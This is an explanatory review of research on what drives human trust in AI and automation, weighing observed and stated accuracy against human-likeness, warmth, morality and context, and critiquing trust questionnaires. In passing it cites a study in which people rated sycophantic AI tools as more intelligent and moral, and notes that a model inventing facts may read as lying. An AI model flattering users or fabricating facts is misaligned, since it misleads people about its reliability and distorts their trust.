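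*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) describes work by Kun Yu and colleagues in which people looked for faulty products in a simulated factory with the help of an automatic system. Their trust settled at a level that reflected the system's accuracy, but failures affected it more than successes did. In *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* (Alhaji, Prilla and Rausch, 2021), 32 people took apart vehicle batteries with a virtual robot, and their trust changed more strongly when it was falling than when it was growing.

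Users can learn this way only if they see how well the machine does. Someone who never finds out that an answer was wrong has no reason to trust the machine less. This is a particular problem with language models because users often ask them about things they don't know. According to *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), earlier research found that people are largely sensitive to whether a model's responses are consistent, but less so to whether they are correct. A reader can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject, but usually needs some knowledge of it to spot a mistake.

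Users must also keep using the machine, or at least keep watching it. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, point out that people can't correct their trust without new evidence, which they may not get until they change what they are doing. For example, someone who gave up on a navigation system after two bad routes will not notice that an update has fixed it.

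Okamura and Yamada also explain why a change in trust need not change behaviour. In their account, people rely on a machine when they think it is more likely to succeed than they are. Suppose a user expects to get 70% of cases right alone, and several failures lower their estimate for the machine from 95% to 75%. A questionnaire would show a large loss of trust, but the user would still do well to rely on the machine.

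### Stated and observed accuracy

Yin and colleagues ran three experiments with almost 3,800 people in total, a few years before chatbots became common. For each of 40 speed dates, participants read about the two people and predicted whether one would want to see the other again. They then saw a machine-learning model's prediction and could change their own.

In the first experiment, all 1,994 participants saw the same predictions from the model. The researchers told some of them nothing about its accuracy, and told the others that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data. They had built four models for which these figures were true. Halfway through, all participants learned their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%. The table shows η², the share of the variation between people that the stated accuracy explained.

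| Measure of trust | Before the feedback | After the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| How often the final answer agreed with the model | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| How often people switched to the model's answer after disagreeing | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Trust rating from 1 to 10 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

Before the feedback, stating the model's accuracy changed both how much people said they trusted it and how often they followed it, even though the model performed the same. The 4.9% for trust ratings is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.22, close to the 0.24 for performance in Yu's meta-analysis. The main difference was between stated accuracies of 70% and 90%. People followed a model with a stated accuracy of 60% or 70% about as often as one with no stated accuracy. After they had seen the model's score, the stated accuracy had much less effect.

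The third experiment tested the effect of that score on 1,042 new participants. The model got 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 dates right, depending on the group. Every group saw the same predictions for the last 20, so any difference in trust had to come from what people had learned in the first half. Observed accuracy significantly affected all three measures of trust, whether the stated accuracy was 50% or 90%.

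Yin and colleagues report p-values for this experiment, not effect sizes, but the effect sizes can be calculated from the p-values if the groups were of equal size. On that assumption, observed accuracy explained about 7% to 8% of the variation in switching and between 5% and 11% of the variation in trust ratings. This is good evidence that a machine's record affects how much people trust it. However, the effect is moderate even though the accuracies compared ranged from barely better than a coin toss to perfect, and more realistic differences in accuracy would presumably have smaller effects.

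People also seemed to judge the model against themselves. In the first experiment, agreement with the model rose after the feedback in every group, even among those who had expected 95% accuracy and then saw 80%. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done as well as the model. Some others had scored above the model's stated accuracy but below its observed accuracy, and they too tended to follow it more after the feedback. Yin and colleagues did this analysis after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than their main results. It fits the meta-analysis by Li, Lai and Wang, in which being better than humans made people more willing to use an AI, but having a low error rate did not.

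This result also qualifies algorithm aversion, the 2015 finding by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it does better than a human. Yin's participants saw the model's total score beside their own, which was usually lower, and got no feedback on individual mistakes. A company that publishes its system's error rate next to the human one may therefore lose less trust than one whose customers find the errors one at a time.

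In the same experiments, age, gender and education made no general difference to trust. Accuracy therefore affected trust more than these three human factors did, but they are also among the weakest human factors in Yu's meta-analysis. Yin and colleagues did not compare accuracy with attitudes to technology, which correlated with trust much more strongly than those three in the meta-analysis.

*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) later tested the effect of a model's confidence in its predictions alongside its accuracy. Confidence affected how accurate people believed the model to be. But stated and observed accuracy generally had more influence than confidence on their trust ratings and their willingness to follow the model, especially after they had seen it perform.

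In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) used analogies to explain a system's accuracy figure. Familiar analogies could make the figure easier to understand, but better understanding did not necessarily lead people to rely on the system more appropriately or to do better with its help.

### An adviser who makes a visible mistake

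*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a single mistake. In the experiment, 157 people played a student planning next semester's courses with an adviser. The adviser worked alone, called on an AI assistant to check the plan, or had an AI monitor the conversation automatically. In half of the conditions, the student picked an invalid course and the adviser failed to notice at first. The mistake was always caught, so every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

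The mistake still lowered trust in the adviser considerably. On a scale from 1 to 100, participants rated their trust in an adviser who worked alone at an average of 85 without a mistake and 64 with one. Across all conditions, the mistake explained 12% of the variance in general trust (η² = 0.12) and 15% of the variance in willingness to use the adviser again. These effects correspond to d values of about 0.75 and 0.84, in the same range as the 0.71 that Hancock and colleagues found for performance in 2011.

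But the adviser who made the mistake was human, so the experiment shows how errors affect trust in a person who may have an AI at hand, and it isn't evidence about trust in machines. It does suggest that people learn from errors in much the same way whoever makes them. The comparison is also limited as a test of competence, because in the conditions without a mistake the student chose valid courses and the adviser had nothing to catch. An adviser who spotted an invalid course at once might have earned more trust than one who missed it or one who had nothing to catch.

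The AI assistant was always right, and when the plan contained a mistake, participants saw the assistant correct it. Yet these participants trusted it no more than those who saw it check a plan and find nothing wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that participants held the adviser responsible for the whole process, and they note that the AI gave no reasons and did not indicate how sure it was. The learning model offers another explanation. If people already expected software to catch a scheduling error, its success did not surprise them and gave them little reason to revise their trust.

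The way the AI took part had no detectable effect on trust in the adviser, the AI or the two together, and a further analysis gave moderate evidence against any such effect. In this design, one visible mistake affected trust more than how the adviser and the AI divided the work of checking. But Kim and colleagues chose a task with moderate stakes, and they expect that the division of work could matter more in medicine or finance.

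### Performance compared with appearance and manner

In three experiments by De Visser and colleagues (2016), people received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more human-like agents fell less as the advice got worse, and the difference grew when people were more uncertain. If this is right, human-likeness acts partly by weakening the effect of performance on trust, and it could lead people to keep trusting a system that has become unreliable.

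A later replication casts doubt on this. In *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with recommendations from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The reliability of the recommendations fell from 100% to 67.5%, then to 50%, then to zero. Trust declined somewhat differently across the agents, but there was little evidence that it held up better for any of them. Unlike in the original study, each participant dealt with all four agents, which left only about six words for each combination of agent and reliability. This makes the study a fairly weak test of how trust changes, though it should have detected the effect if any agent strongly protected trust.

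Other experiments on human-likeness also disagree. In *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness*, Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley found that simple human-like cues did not improve trust in an automated agent. Since the cues did not make the agent seem human either, the result is weak evidence of what real human-likeness would do, but it does suggest that designers can't create trust just by adding a few such cues. In the thesis *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, which used videos of agents, Webb concludes that people may be less likely to base trust on human-like looks or behaviour than on performance.

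By contrast, *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) cites an experiment by Waytz and colleagues in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had human-like features. It also cites Natarajan and Gombolay, who varied several features of a robot that helped people make decisions and found that anthropomorphism was one of the strongest predictors of both trust and compliance. According to Alhaji and colleagues, the robot's physical presence had no significant influence on trust in that study. This contradicts the 2011 meta-analysis, in which proximity had the largest and most consistent effect of any attribute.

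Explanations of how a model works have affected trust less, relative to accuracy, than Yu's averages might suggest. Yin and colleagues cite experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others that found no evidence that people were more willing to trust a transparent model than a black box. They also cite Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward, who showed people pairs of models for predicting whether offenders would reoffend and asked which they preferred. People generally gave the most weight to the size of the data set, the source of the algorithm and the stated accuracy, and considered transparency less often. They may have taken the first two as signs of accuracy, since a model built on more data is often better.

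In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people had more than 2,000 conversations with language-model chatbots that varied in warmth, competence (capability and coherence) and empathy. Warmth, competence and cognitive empathy (understanding how someone feels, as opposed to sharing the feeling) all predicted trust, so performance was not the only factor that mattered. The paper's summary of the results does not rank these factors.

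Warmth also predicted how useful and how frustrating people found the chatbot. A chatbot's manner may therefore affect how people judge its performance as well as how much they trust it, which would inflate the correlation between perceived performance and trust in surveys. The effects were larger for personal subjects, such as relationship advice, than for factual ones. Similarly, Zhang's team found that performance mattered most when people used an assistant for practical purposes.

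### Whether people act on their trust

Many of these results concern what people say, which doesn't always match what they do. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), a home companion robot worked correctly for some participants and was faulty for others, and then made several unusual requests. People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but its faults did not seem to make much difference to whether they did what it asked. What it asked them to do mattered more, particularly whether they could undo it.

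In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016), each participant first interacted with a robot in an ordinary situation and saw how it behaved. The researchers then set off a fire alarm and filled the building with artificial smoke, and the participant had to decide whether to follow the robot. According to CBS News, every volunteer followed it, however badly it had performed before. The researchers had not expected this, because people in earlier simulations without an emergency had been less likely to trust a faulty robot.

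Everyone followed the robot, so no factor could predict who would, and the experiment can't rank performance against anything else. It does show that people may rely on a machine despite its poor record. The researchers thought that, under stress, people saw the robot as an authority. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations they considered. Participants may have realised that they were not in danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought that the experiment required it. They were also young university students, who may trust technology more than most people do. If one of these explanations is right, the result is weaker evidence of how people would behave in a real fire.

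A US Army study avoids some of these problems because its participants were professionals doing a task like their own work. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested 17 military aviators who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. Each completed four five-minute trials of a simulation with four simultaneous tasks. The aviators could switch on automation for any task at any time, and the system prompted them to do so when they fell behind. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% in the other two.

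The aviators used the automation about equally at both levels of reliability. Neither their trust ratings nor their general propensity to trust automation predicted how much they used it, although that propensity did predict the ratings. The type of task predicted use much better. Aviators switched on the automation without a prompt in 59 of 68 cases for managing resources, 51 for tracking a target, 25 for communications and 24 for monitoring systems. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high.

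On this evidence, contextual factors predict what operators do better than either performance or trust. But with only 17 people, the study could easily have missed even a true correlation of 0.4 between trust and use. The test of reliability is stronger, because each aviator experienced both levels, but it covers a narrow range. Someone busy with four tasks may not notice in five minutes whether a machine is right 70% or 90% of the time. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both levels good enough. That would have been reasonable, since the aviators scored higher the more they used the automation. The study also didn't test whether reliability affected the trust ratings, so it provides no evidence on that part of the performance claim.

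Okamura and Yamada tested a much larger drop in performance and made it easy to see. Participants inspected roads for potholes with a simulated drone, and at each of 30 checkpoints they chose between the drone's automatic inspection and checking the picture themselves. The automatic inspection was 90% reliable in good weather but fell to 50% in bad weather, below the 75% or more that the researchers expected people to achieve by eye. An indicator always showed the current reliability, and people who chose the automatic inspection saw its result next to a picture of the road.

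Participants who had only this information kept relying on the drone when they should have taken over. Others had the same information but also received a cue, such as a warning sign, a falling tone or a short message, when they relied on the drone too much. These cues significantly changed their choices. For performance to affect behaviour, it seems that people must be paying attention to it when it changes, not just able to see it.

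A machine's appearance can have just as little effect on people's behaviour. In the two experiments of the thesis *Do not fear your robot overlords*, people watched a video of a crime and then read a misleading witness statement, supposedly prepared by a robot. The robot looked human, mechanical or something in between. Its appearance made no difference to how far the statement misled people, even when the researchers drew participants' attention to how much they trusted the source. The weak link between performance and behaviour therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a machine's attributes affect behaviour more.

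Some kinds of behaviour do follow performance. In Yin's experiments, observed accuracy affected both how people rated the model and how often they switched to its answer. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and found that the more operators trusted an automated system's performance, the less often they looked at it. Trust in how the system worked, or in its purpose, had no such relation. This is a correlation, but it is based on eye movements instead of a second questionnaire.

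Differences between the tasks may explain why people's behaviour follows the machine's performance in some experiments and not in others. Yin's participants had time to consider each prediction, and those given an accuracy figure saw it again every time. The aviators had too much to do, and the people in the smoke had to decide quickly. Okamura and Yamada's participants had time and information, but they had already got used to a drone that worked. No experiment has varied all these conditions together, so this explanation remains a guess.

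### Timing and combinations of factors

The timing of errors can matter more than their number. Robinette's team found that only errors during the emergency itself persuaded people not to follow the robot. Even then, The Christian Science Monitor reports, some people followed it towards a dark room blocked off by furniture. A simple learning model doesn't predict this effect of timing, because errors a few minutes earlier should also have lowered trust. People may have treated guiding someone in a fire as a separate skill, or stress may have made them forget the earlier errors.

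The factors related to trust may also depend on whether trust is rising or falling. In the experiment by Alhaji and colleagues, faith in the robot and its perceived reliability, dependability and predictability were all related to trust while trust was growing, but showed no such relation while it was falling. With 32 participants, the experiment could have missed some real relations. Still, a single measurement of trust, as in most studies in the 2011 meta-analysis, can't show whether trust is rising or falling.

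Performance can also change the effect of other factors. In the second part of the same experiment, Alhaji and colleagues varied both the robot's reliability and the accuracy of its spoken feedback about what it could do. Accurate feedback preserved trust when people had reason to expect a failure, but made no difference when the robot worked reliably. Suppose a failure lowers trust by 0.8 standard deviations without a warning and by 0.2 with one. A meta-analysis with equal numbers of both kinds of study would give an average drop of 0.5, which is not accurate for either kind.

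In Yin's second experiment, with 757 participants, the effect of a model's stated accuracy similarly depended on how well people saw it perform. People followed the model more when its stated accuracy was 90% than when it was 60%, and still did after seeing it get everything right. The difference disappeared after they saw it get only 55% right. In the third experiment, which compared stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, the wider gap had an effect even on people who had seen the poor score. A high stated accuracy thus seems to lose most of its effect, though perhaps not all of it, once users see the system do badly.

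How a machine behaves after an error also matters. In de Visser's experiments, human-like attempts to repair trust largely removed the differences between the computer, the avatar and the human. *Friendly but Faulty* (Giorgi, Tirotto and colleagues, 2022) reviews other experiments on robots that make mistakes. People tended to see a robot as more capable if it acknowledged its mistake and said it would put it right, and as more likeable if it only apologised. In one experiment people liked a faulty humanoid robot better than a faultless one, although liking a robot is not the same as trusting it. Giorgi and colleagues add that such repairs may work less well when an error has serious consequences. Most of the experiments they describe involved card games, toy bricks or simple household chores.

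## What surveys show about perceived competence

In a survey, the same people rate many possible influences on trust, so researchers can compare them in a single statistical model. Meta-analyses rarely allow this, because studies of accuracy and studies of human-likeness usually involve different people, tasks and machines. Surveys measure opinions, however, so they can show how closely trust follows a machine's perceived ability but not how well the machine actually works.

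### Nineteen factors in one Chinese survey

*Warmth, Competence, and the Determinants of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,187 adults aged 18 to 60 in mainland China, conducted in autumn 2023. The researchers sampled each region in proportion to its population and set quotas for age and sex. Participants rated their trust in AI in general, along with 19 factors that the researchers sorted into the three groups used by Kaplan's team. Six factors concerned the user, five the context and eight the AI: its warmth, competence, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, protection of privacy and likeness to humans.

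Warmth here means the belief that AI has good intentions and will act in the user's interests. A cheerful chatbot would not count as warm if people thought its maker had designed it to exploit them.

| Factors in the model | Share of variance in trust explained |
|---|---|
| Warmth and competence only | 47.3% |
| All eight AI factors | 53.6% |
| All five context factors | 41.2% |
| All six user factors | 40.3% |
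| All 19 factors | 56.6% |

The AI factors explain the most, partly because they are the largest group, but the groups' shares overlap a great deal. The user factors and the context factors each explain about 40% by themselves, yet adding all 11 of them to the eight AI factors raises the total by only three percentage points. People who enjoy technology, or whose friends use AI, presumably also tend to rate AI as capable and well-meaning, and the model doesn't show which came first.

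Warmth had the highest correlation with trust (0.63) and competence the second highest (0.60), a narrow gap of about two standard errors. The two ratings also correlate with each other at 0.58. In a model with only these two factors, the published correlations imply standardised coefficients of about 0.42 for warmth and 0.35 for competence. For example, if two people give the same competence rating but their warmth ratings are one standard deviation apart, their trust is predicted to differ by about 0.42 standard deviations. Competence alone would explain 36% of the variance in trust, but it adds only about eight percentage points once warmth is in the model.

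Robustness came third when the researchers added factors one at a time, each time choosing the one that improved the model most. They treat robustness as reliability and repeatable results, so both it and competence would count as performance under the 2011 scheme. Two of the top three factors are therefore about perceived performance. But this method can leave out a factor because it overlaps with one already chosen, so the order of the later factors doesn't mean much.

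Competence also made more difference to people who thought AI was warm, though the interaction was small (β = 0.096). If the average coefficient for competence is 0.35, it rises to roughly 0.45 for people one standard deviation above the mean on warmth and falls to roughly 0.25 for people one standard deviation below. This makes sense, since people have less reason to trust a capable machine if they think it works against their interests.

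The trust questions may have biased the results towards warmth. One of the eight items was "I am willing to allow AI to make all decisions", which gives respondents reason to think about what AI is for and whose interests it serves. People asked whether they would follow a route planner may think mainly about whether its directions are accurate.

### Attitudes and belonging in twelve countries

A larger survey links trust to the user instead. In *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries*, Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 11,259 people on six continents who had used AI tools. The survey measured trust in AI with a single question, answered from 1 to 7, and the researchers ran the same regression in each country. The averages below are simple means of the twelve published coefficients.

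| Predictor | Standardised coefficient | Average | Countries where significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive attitudes towards AI | 0.21 to 0.41 | 0.33 | 12 |
| Relatedness when using technology | 0.19 to 0.40 | 0.29 | 12 |
| Confidence in learning to use AI | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.11 | 9 |
| Autonomy when using technology | −0.09 to 0.24 | 0.03 | 4 |
| User's own competence with technology | −0.02 to 0.07 | 0.02 | 1 |

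Relatedness is the feeling that technology has brought people closer to those who matter to them. Competence in this table refers to users' sense of their own ability, such as whether new technologies make them feel insecure about it. Cvetkovic and colleagues didn't ask how competent people thought AI was, so their results can't show whether perceived AI ability would have ranked above or below attitudes and relatedness.

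Perceived ability probably enters the model anyway, as part of attitudes. Participants with positive attitudes agreed, for example, that AI has many beneficial applications, which is hard to believe of a technology that doesn't work. The Chinese results suggest how much the choice of factors matters. User factors explained 40% of the variance there when they were the only factors in the model, and the twelve-country models, which contain no ratings of AI's competence or warmth, explained between 28% (Ireland) and 50% (the United States).

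The result for relatedness is consistent but hard to interpret. Relatedness also predicted trust in social media companies in all twelve countries, with an average coefficient of 0.32, slightly higher than for AI, so it may reflect general goodwill towards technology and the firms behind it. The wording of the questions could also contribute. The sample items for relatedness and attitudes describe good things, while those for autonomy and competence describe bad experiences, such as technology making people do things they don't want to do. People who habitually choose high numbers would seem to have more relatedness, better attitudes and more trust.

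### What trust questionnaires ask about

Surveys are hard to compare because researchers measure trust in so many ways. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, found that 173 experimental works on trust in machines used 62 different questionnaires. About a third of the experiments used one that the researchers had developed themselves. Nearly half of the 62 had no evidence of quality, or only a basic check that their items were consistent with each other.

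Razin and Feigh then compared the 25 questionnaires that divide trust into several factors and report evidence that those factors are reliable and valid. Capability is the most common factor, appearing in 19 of them (76%). It covers whether the system can do the task, does it reliably and recovers from errors. Affective trust, the belief that the system will support the user's goals, appears in 15, and general trust, measured by asking about trust directly, appears in 14. Only nine cover the expectation that the system will follow rules and norms, which Razin and Feigh call structural trust.

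Researchers thus ask about capability more than any other topic when they measure trust. They may do so because it is easy to ask about, so its frequency in questionnaires does not show that it matters most to trust.

To see how the factors relate, the two researchers combined the regression models from 15 questionnaire studies. Faith in technology, a general attitude people bring with them, predicted capability-based trust and, more weakly, the intention to use a system. Emotional reactions and the sense that a situation is normal had partial correlations (those that remain after allowing for other variables) of 0.33 to 0.47 with later factors, including general trust and the intention to use the system. Familiarity had partial correlations of 0.1 to 0.42. These influences weaken as people gain experience. In one earlier study, likeability alone could account for whether people used a system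 at first.

On this model, attitudes and feelings affect trust partly through what people believe a machine can do, so they are not simply alternatives to capability as explanations of trust. The evidence is patchy, however. The studies had between 30 and 625 participants, and one tested a single link between factors while another tested 19.

Razin and Feigh also treat capability as a kind of trust, whereas the meta-analyses treat perceived ability as a predictor of trust. Razin and Feigh admit that the line between trust and its antecedents isn't sharp. But if believing that a machine is competent is already part of trusting it, a high correlation between the two is unsurprising, and designers can learn little from it about how to win trust.

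### Why ratings of competence and trust agree so closely

Yu's pooled correlations with trust were 0.70 for perceived ability and 0.24 for performance. Some of that difference could come from how researchers collect the ratings.

Overlapping questions are the easiest problem to see. The most widely used scale, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000, contains these two items next to each other, as reproduced in *Supplementary Materials for “How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?”*:

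- "The system is reliable."
- "I can trust the system."

Both answers count towards the trust score. If a researcher also asks about reliability as a possible influence on trust, participants answer much the same question twice, and the researcher then correlates the answers.

Including competence items in a trust scale can inflate the correlation between perceived competence and trust. Suppose that a trust scale has six equally variable items, that one asks about competence and that the other five correlate with each other at 0.5. Even if the competence item were unrelated to the other five, it would correlate with the total at 0.25, because it is part of the total. Real studies usually measure competence with a separate, slightly differently worded scale, so the inflation would be somewhat smaller, but several overlapping items would make it larger.

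The overlap also affects experiments. Ross, whose dissertation supplied much of the 2011 evidence on performance, used a questionnaire to ask people how much they trusted a teammate's decisions, how effective and free of errors the teammate was, and what percentage of its answers were correct. Any score that combined these items would rise with the teammate's accuracy even if people were no more willing to depend on it.

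Another problem is that the same person usually rates both competence and trust, often within a few minutes. A tendency to give high marks to everything, or a good mood, can raise both ratings. If such influences account for 15% of the variance in each rating, they produce a correlation of 0.15 even if nothing else connects the two. Li, Wu and colleagues looked for this with a Harman test, which checks whether a single factor dominates all the answers. The largest factor accounted for 28.9% of the variance, below the usual limit of 50%. This result rules out an extreme bias, but not one of the size in the example.

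Trust may also affect how people judge competence. Someone who trusts a navigation system may blame a late arrival on traffic, while someone who distrusts it blames the route. The mediation models in the Chinese survey assume that warmth and competence lead to trust, but participants rated everything at the same time, so the same correlations would appear if trust came first. There is also evidence that a system's manner affects perceived ability. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychology of trust, cites a study in which people saw sycophantic AI tools as more intelligent and more moral. Flattery doesn't make a system more accurate, so the ratings of competence, at least in that study, reflected something other than accuracy.

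These problems also affect the result for warmth. The same people rated AI's warmth and their trust in it, and liking AI could raise both ratings. The 0.63 for warmth is no more reliable than the 0.60 for competence, and their order depends on which is more inflated.

### Perception as the route from performance to trust

Defenders of the performance claim can reasonably reply that a machine's accuracy can't affect a person's trust until that person notices it or hears about it, so actual performance affects trust only through perceived ability. Because people learn about performance imperfectly, it should correlate with trust less strongly than perceived ability does.

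If performance affects trust only by this route, the correlations should multiply:

r(performance, trust) = r(performance, perceived ability) × r(perceived ability, trust)

Yu's figures give a correlation of 0.24 between performance and trust, and 0.70 between perceived ability and trust. If performance affects trust only through perceived ability, the correlation between performance and perceived ability would have to be 0.34 (0.34 × 0.70 = 0.24), which is plausible. But if the true correlation between perceived ability and trust is only 0.40, and the rest comes from overlapping items and rating habits, performance would need a correlation of 0.60 with perceived ability. That is also possible if users see the results of their decisions. The pooled figures fit both accounts, and they are at best a rough guide because Yu's performance category includes some perceptions, such as usefulness.

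The strongest evidence for the reply comes from an experiment that made performance obvious. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) showed 1,485 people videos of a chatbot and an automated car. Each participant saw one system work well and the other fail. The bad chatbot got basic facts wrong, such as saying the sky is brown, and the bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, and 4.10 for the good car and 2.06 for the bad one. These differences correspond to d values of about 2.0 for the chatbots and 1.6 for the cars, more than twice the 0.71 in the 2011 meta-analysis.

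So people change their ratings sharply when they see a machine fail. But the contrast was extreme, so we can infer little from it about how people would rate a good system against a slightly better one. Scharowski and colleagues also used the Jian scale, so part of the change may be in items such as "reliable" and "dependable". They found that the scale works better as separate measures of trust and distrust than as a single score. The two correlated at −0.70, so a fall in trust isn't quite the same as a rise in distrust, although the wording of the negative items may explain some of the separation.

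Researchers could separate the two accounts by changing trust while holding performance constant. They might show all participants the same 50 answers from an AI adviser and tell half of them that its maker earns a commission on what it recommends. If that half then gave a lower estimate of how many answers were correct, distrust would be lowering their judgement of the adviser's competence. If they trusted the adviser less but gave the same estimate as the other participants, their judgement of its competence would be unaffected by distrust.

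The reverse experiment would vary the adviser's accuracy and measure perceived competence by asking participants to estimate the percentage of its answers that are correct. The amount of money they stake on the next answer without checking it could measure trust. If the perception account is right, participants' estimates should explain most of the effect of accuracy on their stakes. Using money also avoids relying on trust ratings, which did not predict how much aviators used the automation in the Army experiment.

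A simpler check would have one group of people rate the competence of, say, 30 AI systems and a second group rate their trust in the same systems. A high correlation between the groups' average ratings couldn't come from individual rating habits or moods, though it could still reflect the systems' general reputations.

### Morality as well as performance

Everett and colleagues accept that perceived performance is a key predictor of trust in AI, but argue that it covers only half of what people judge. They distinguish performance trust, the confidence that a system is reliable and able, from moral trust, the belief that it is ethical and sincere. People can trust a system in either way without trusting it in the other. They give the example of autonomous weapons, which might be more efficient than human soldiers but are strongly distrusted, largely because people see them as less moral.

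They suggest that researchers could reasonably concentrate on performance when machines had narrow jobs, because people don't worry much about the integrity of a device like a thermostat. A chatbot that gives personal advice, or a system that recommends who should get parole, raises questions about motives and fairness as well as accuracy.

Some philosophers argue that talk of moral trust in machines is a mistake, because a machine has no intentions and people can only rely on it, as they rely on a chair. Everett's team answers that how people think about machines is a separate question. Users can judge a system to be insincere even if it is incapable of sincerity, and that judgement can affect their trust. In one study the team cites, participants found it natural to say that they trusted an AI but not that they trusted the moon.

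There is evidence that morality matters too, including work in which people found an AI more trustworthy when either its performance or its morality improved. Which matters more depends on the system. In a study of 20 AI systems, performance was the stronger indicator of trust for some, such as Google Maps, and morality for others, such as autonomous killer drones. Everett and colleagues also report that, in Kaplan's meta-analysis, performance predicted trust in algorithms and automated vehicles relatively better than trust in robots and chatbots.

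The 2011 meta-analysis ranked performance first among the factors researchers had tested, but it had no category for whether a machine is honest or whose interests it serves. This is partly because of how trust is measured. Of the 12 trust scales that Everett and colleagues compare, only six have items on both performance and morality, and some of those combine the two in one score.

Morality would not necessarily have been the stronger predictor. In Yu's data, perceived ability correlated with trust in AI far more strongly than benevolence or integrity did. The Chinese survey, in which warmth mattered slightly more than competence, covered AI in general, while most of the systems in Yu's studies gave advice or did a particular job. People may care more about an AI's intentions when they imagine it running things than when they use it to pick a film. An experiment that varied a system's accuracy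 and its honesty by comparable amounts would be better evidence than either result.

Moral behaviour doesn't always increase trust. In research that Everett's team cites, people had more trust in self-driving cars that protect their passengers than in ones that protect pedestrians. People were also less likely to see an AI's unfair decision as unjust when they gained from it.

Performance and morality can also be hard to tell apart. When a language model invents a fact, one user may see it as an error while another sees it as a lie. A researcher who codes it as a performance failure will attribute all the resulting loss of trust to performance, including any loss that occurred because the model seemed dishonest.
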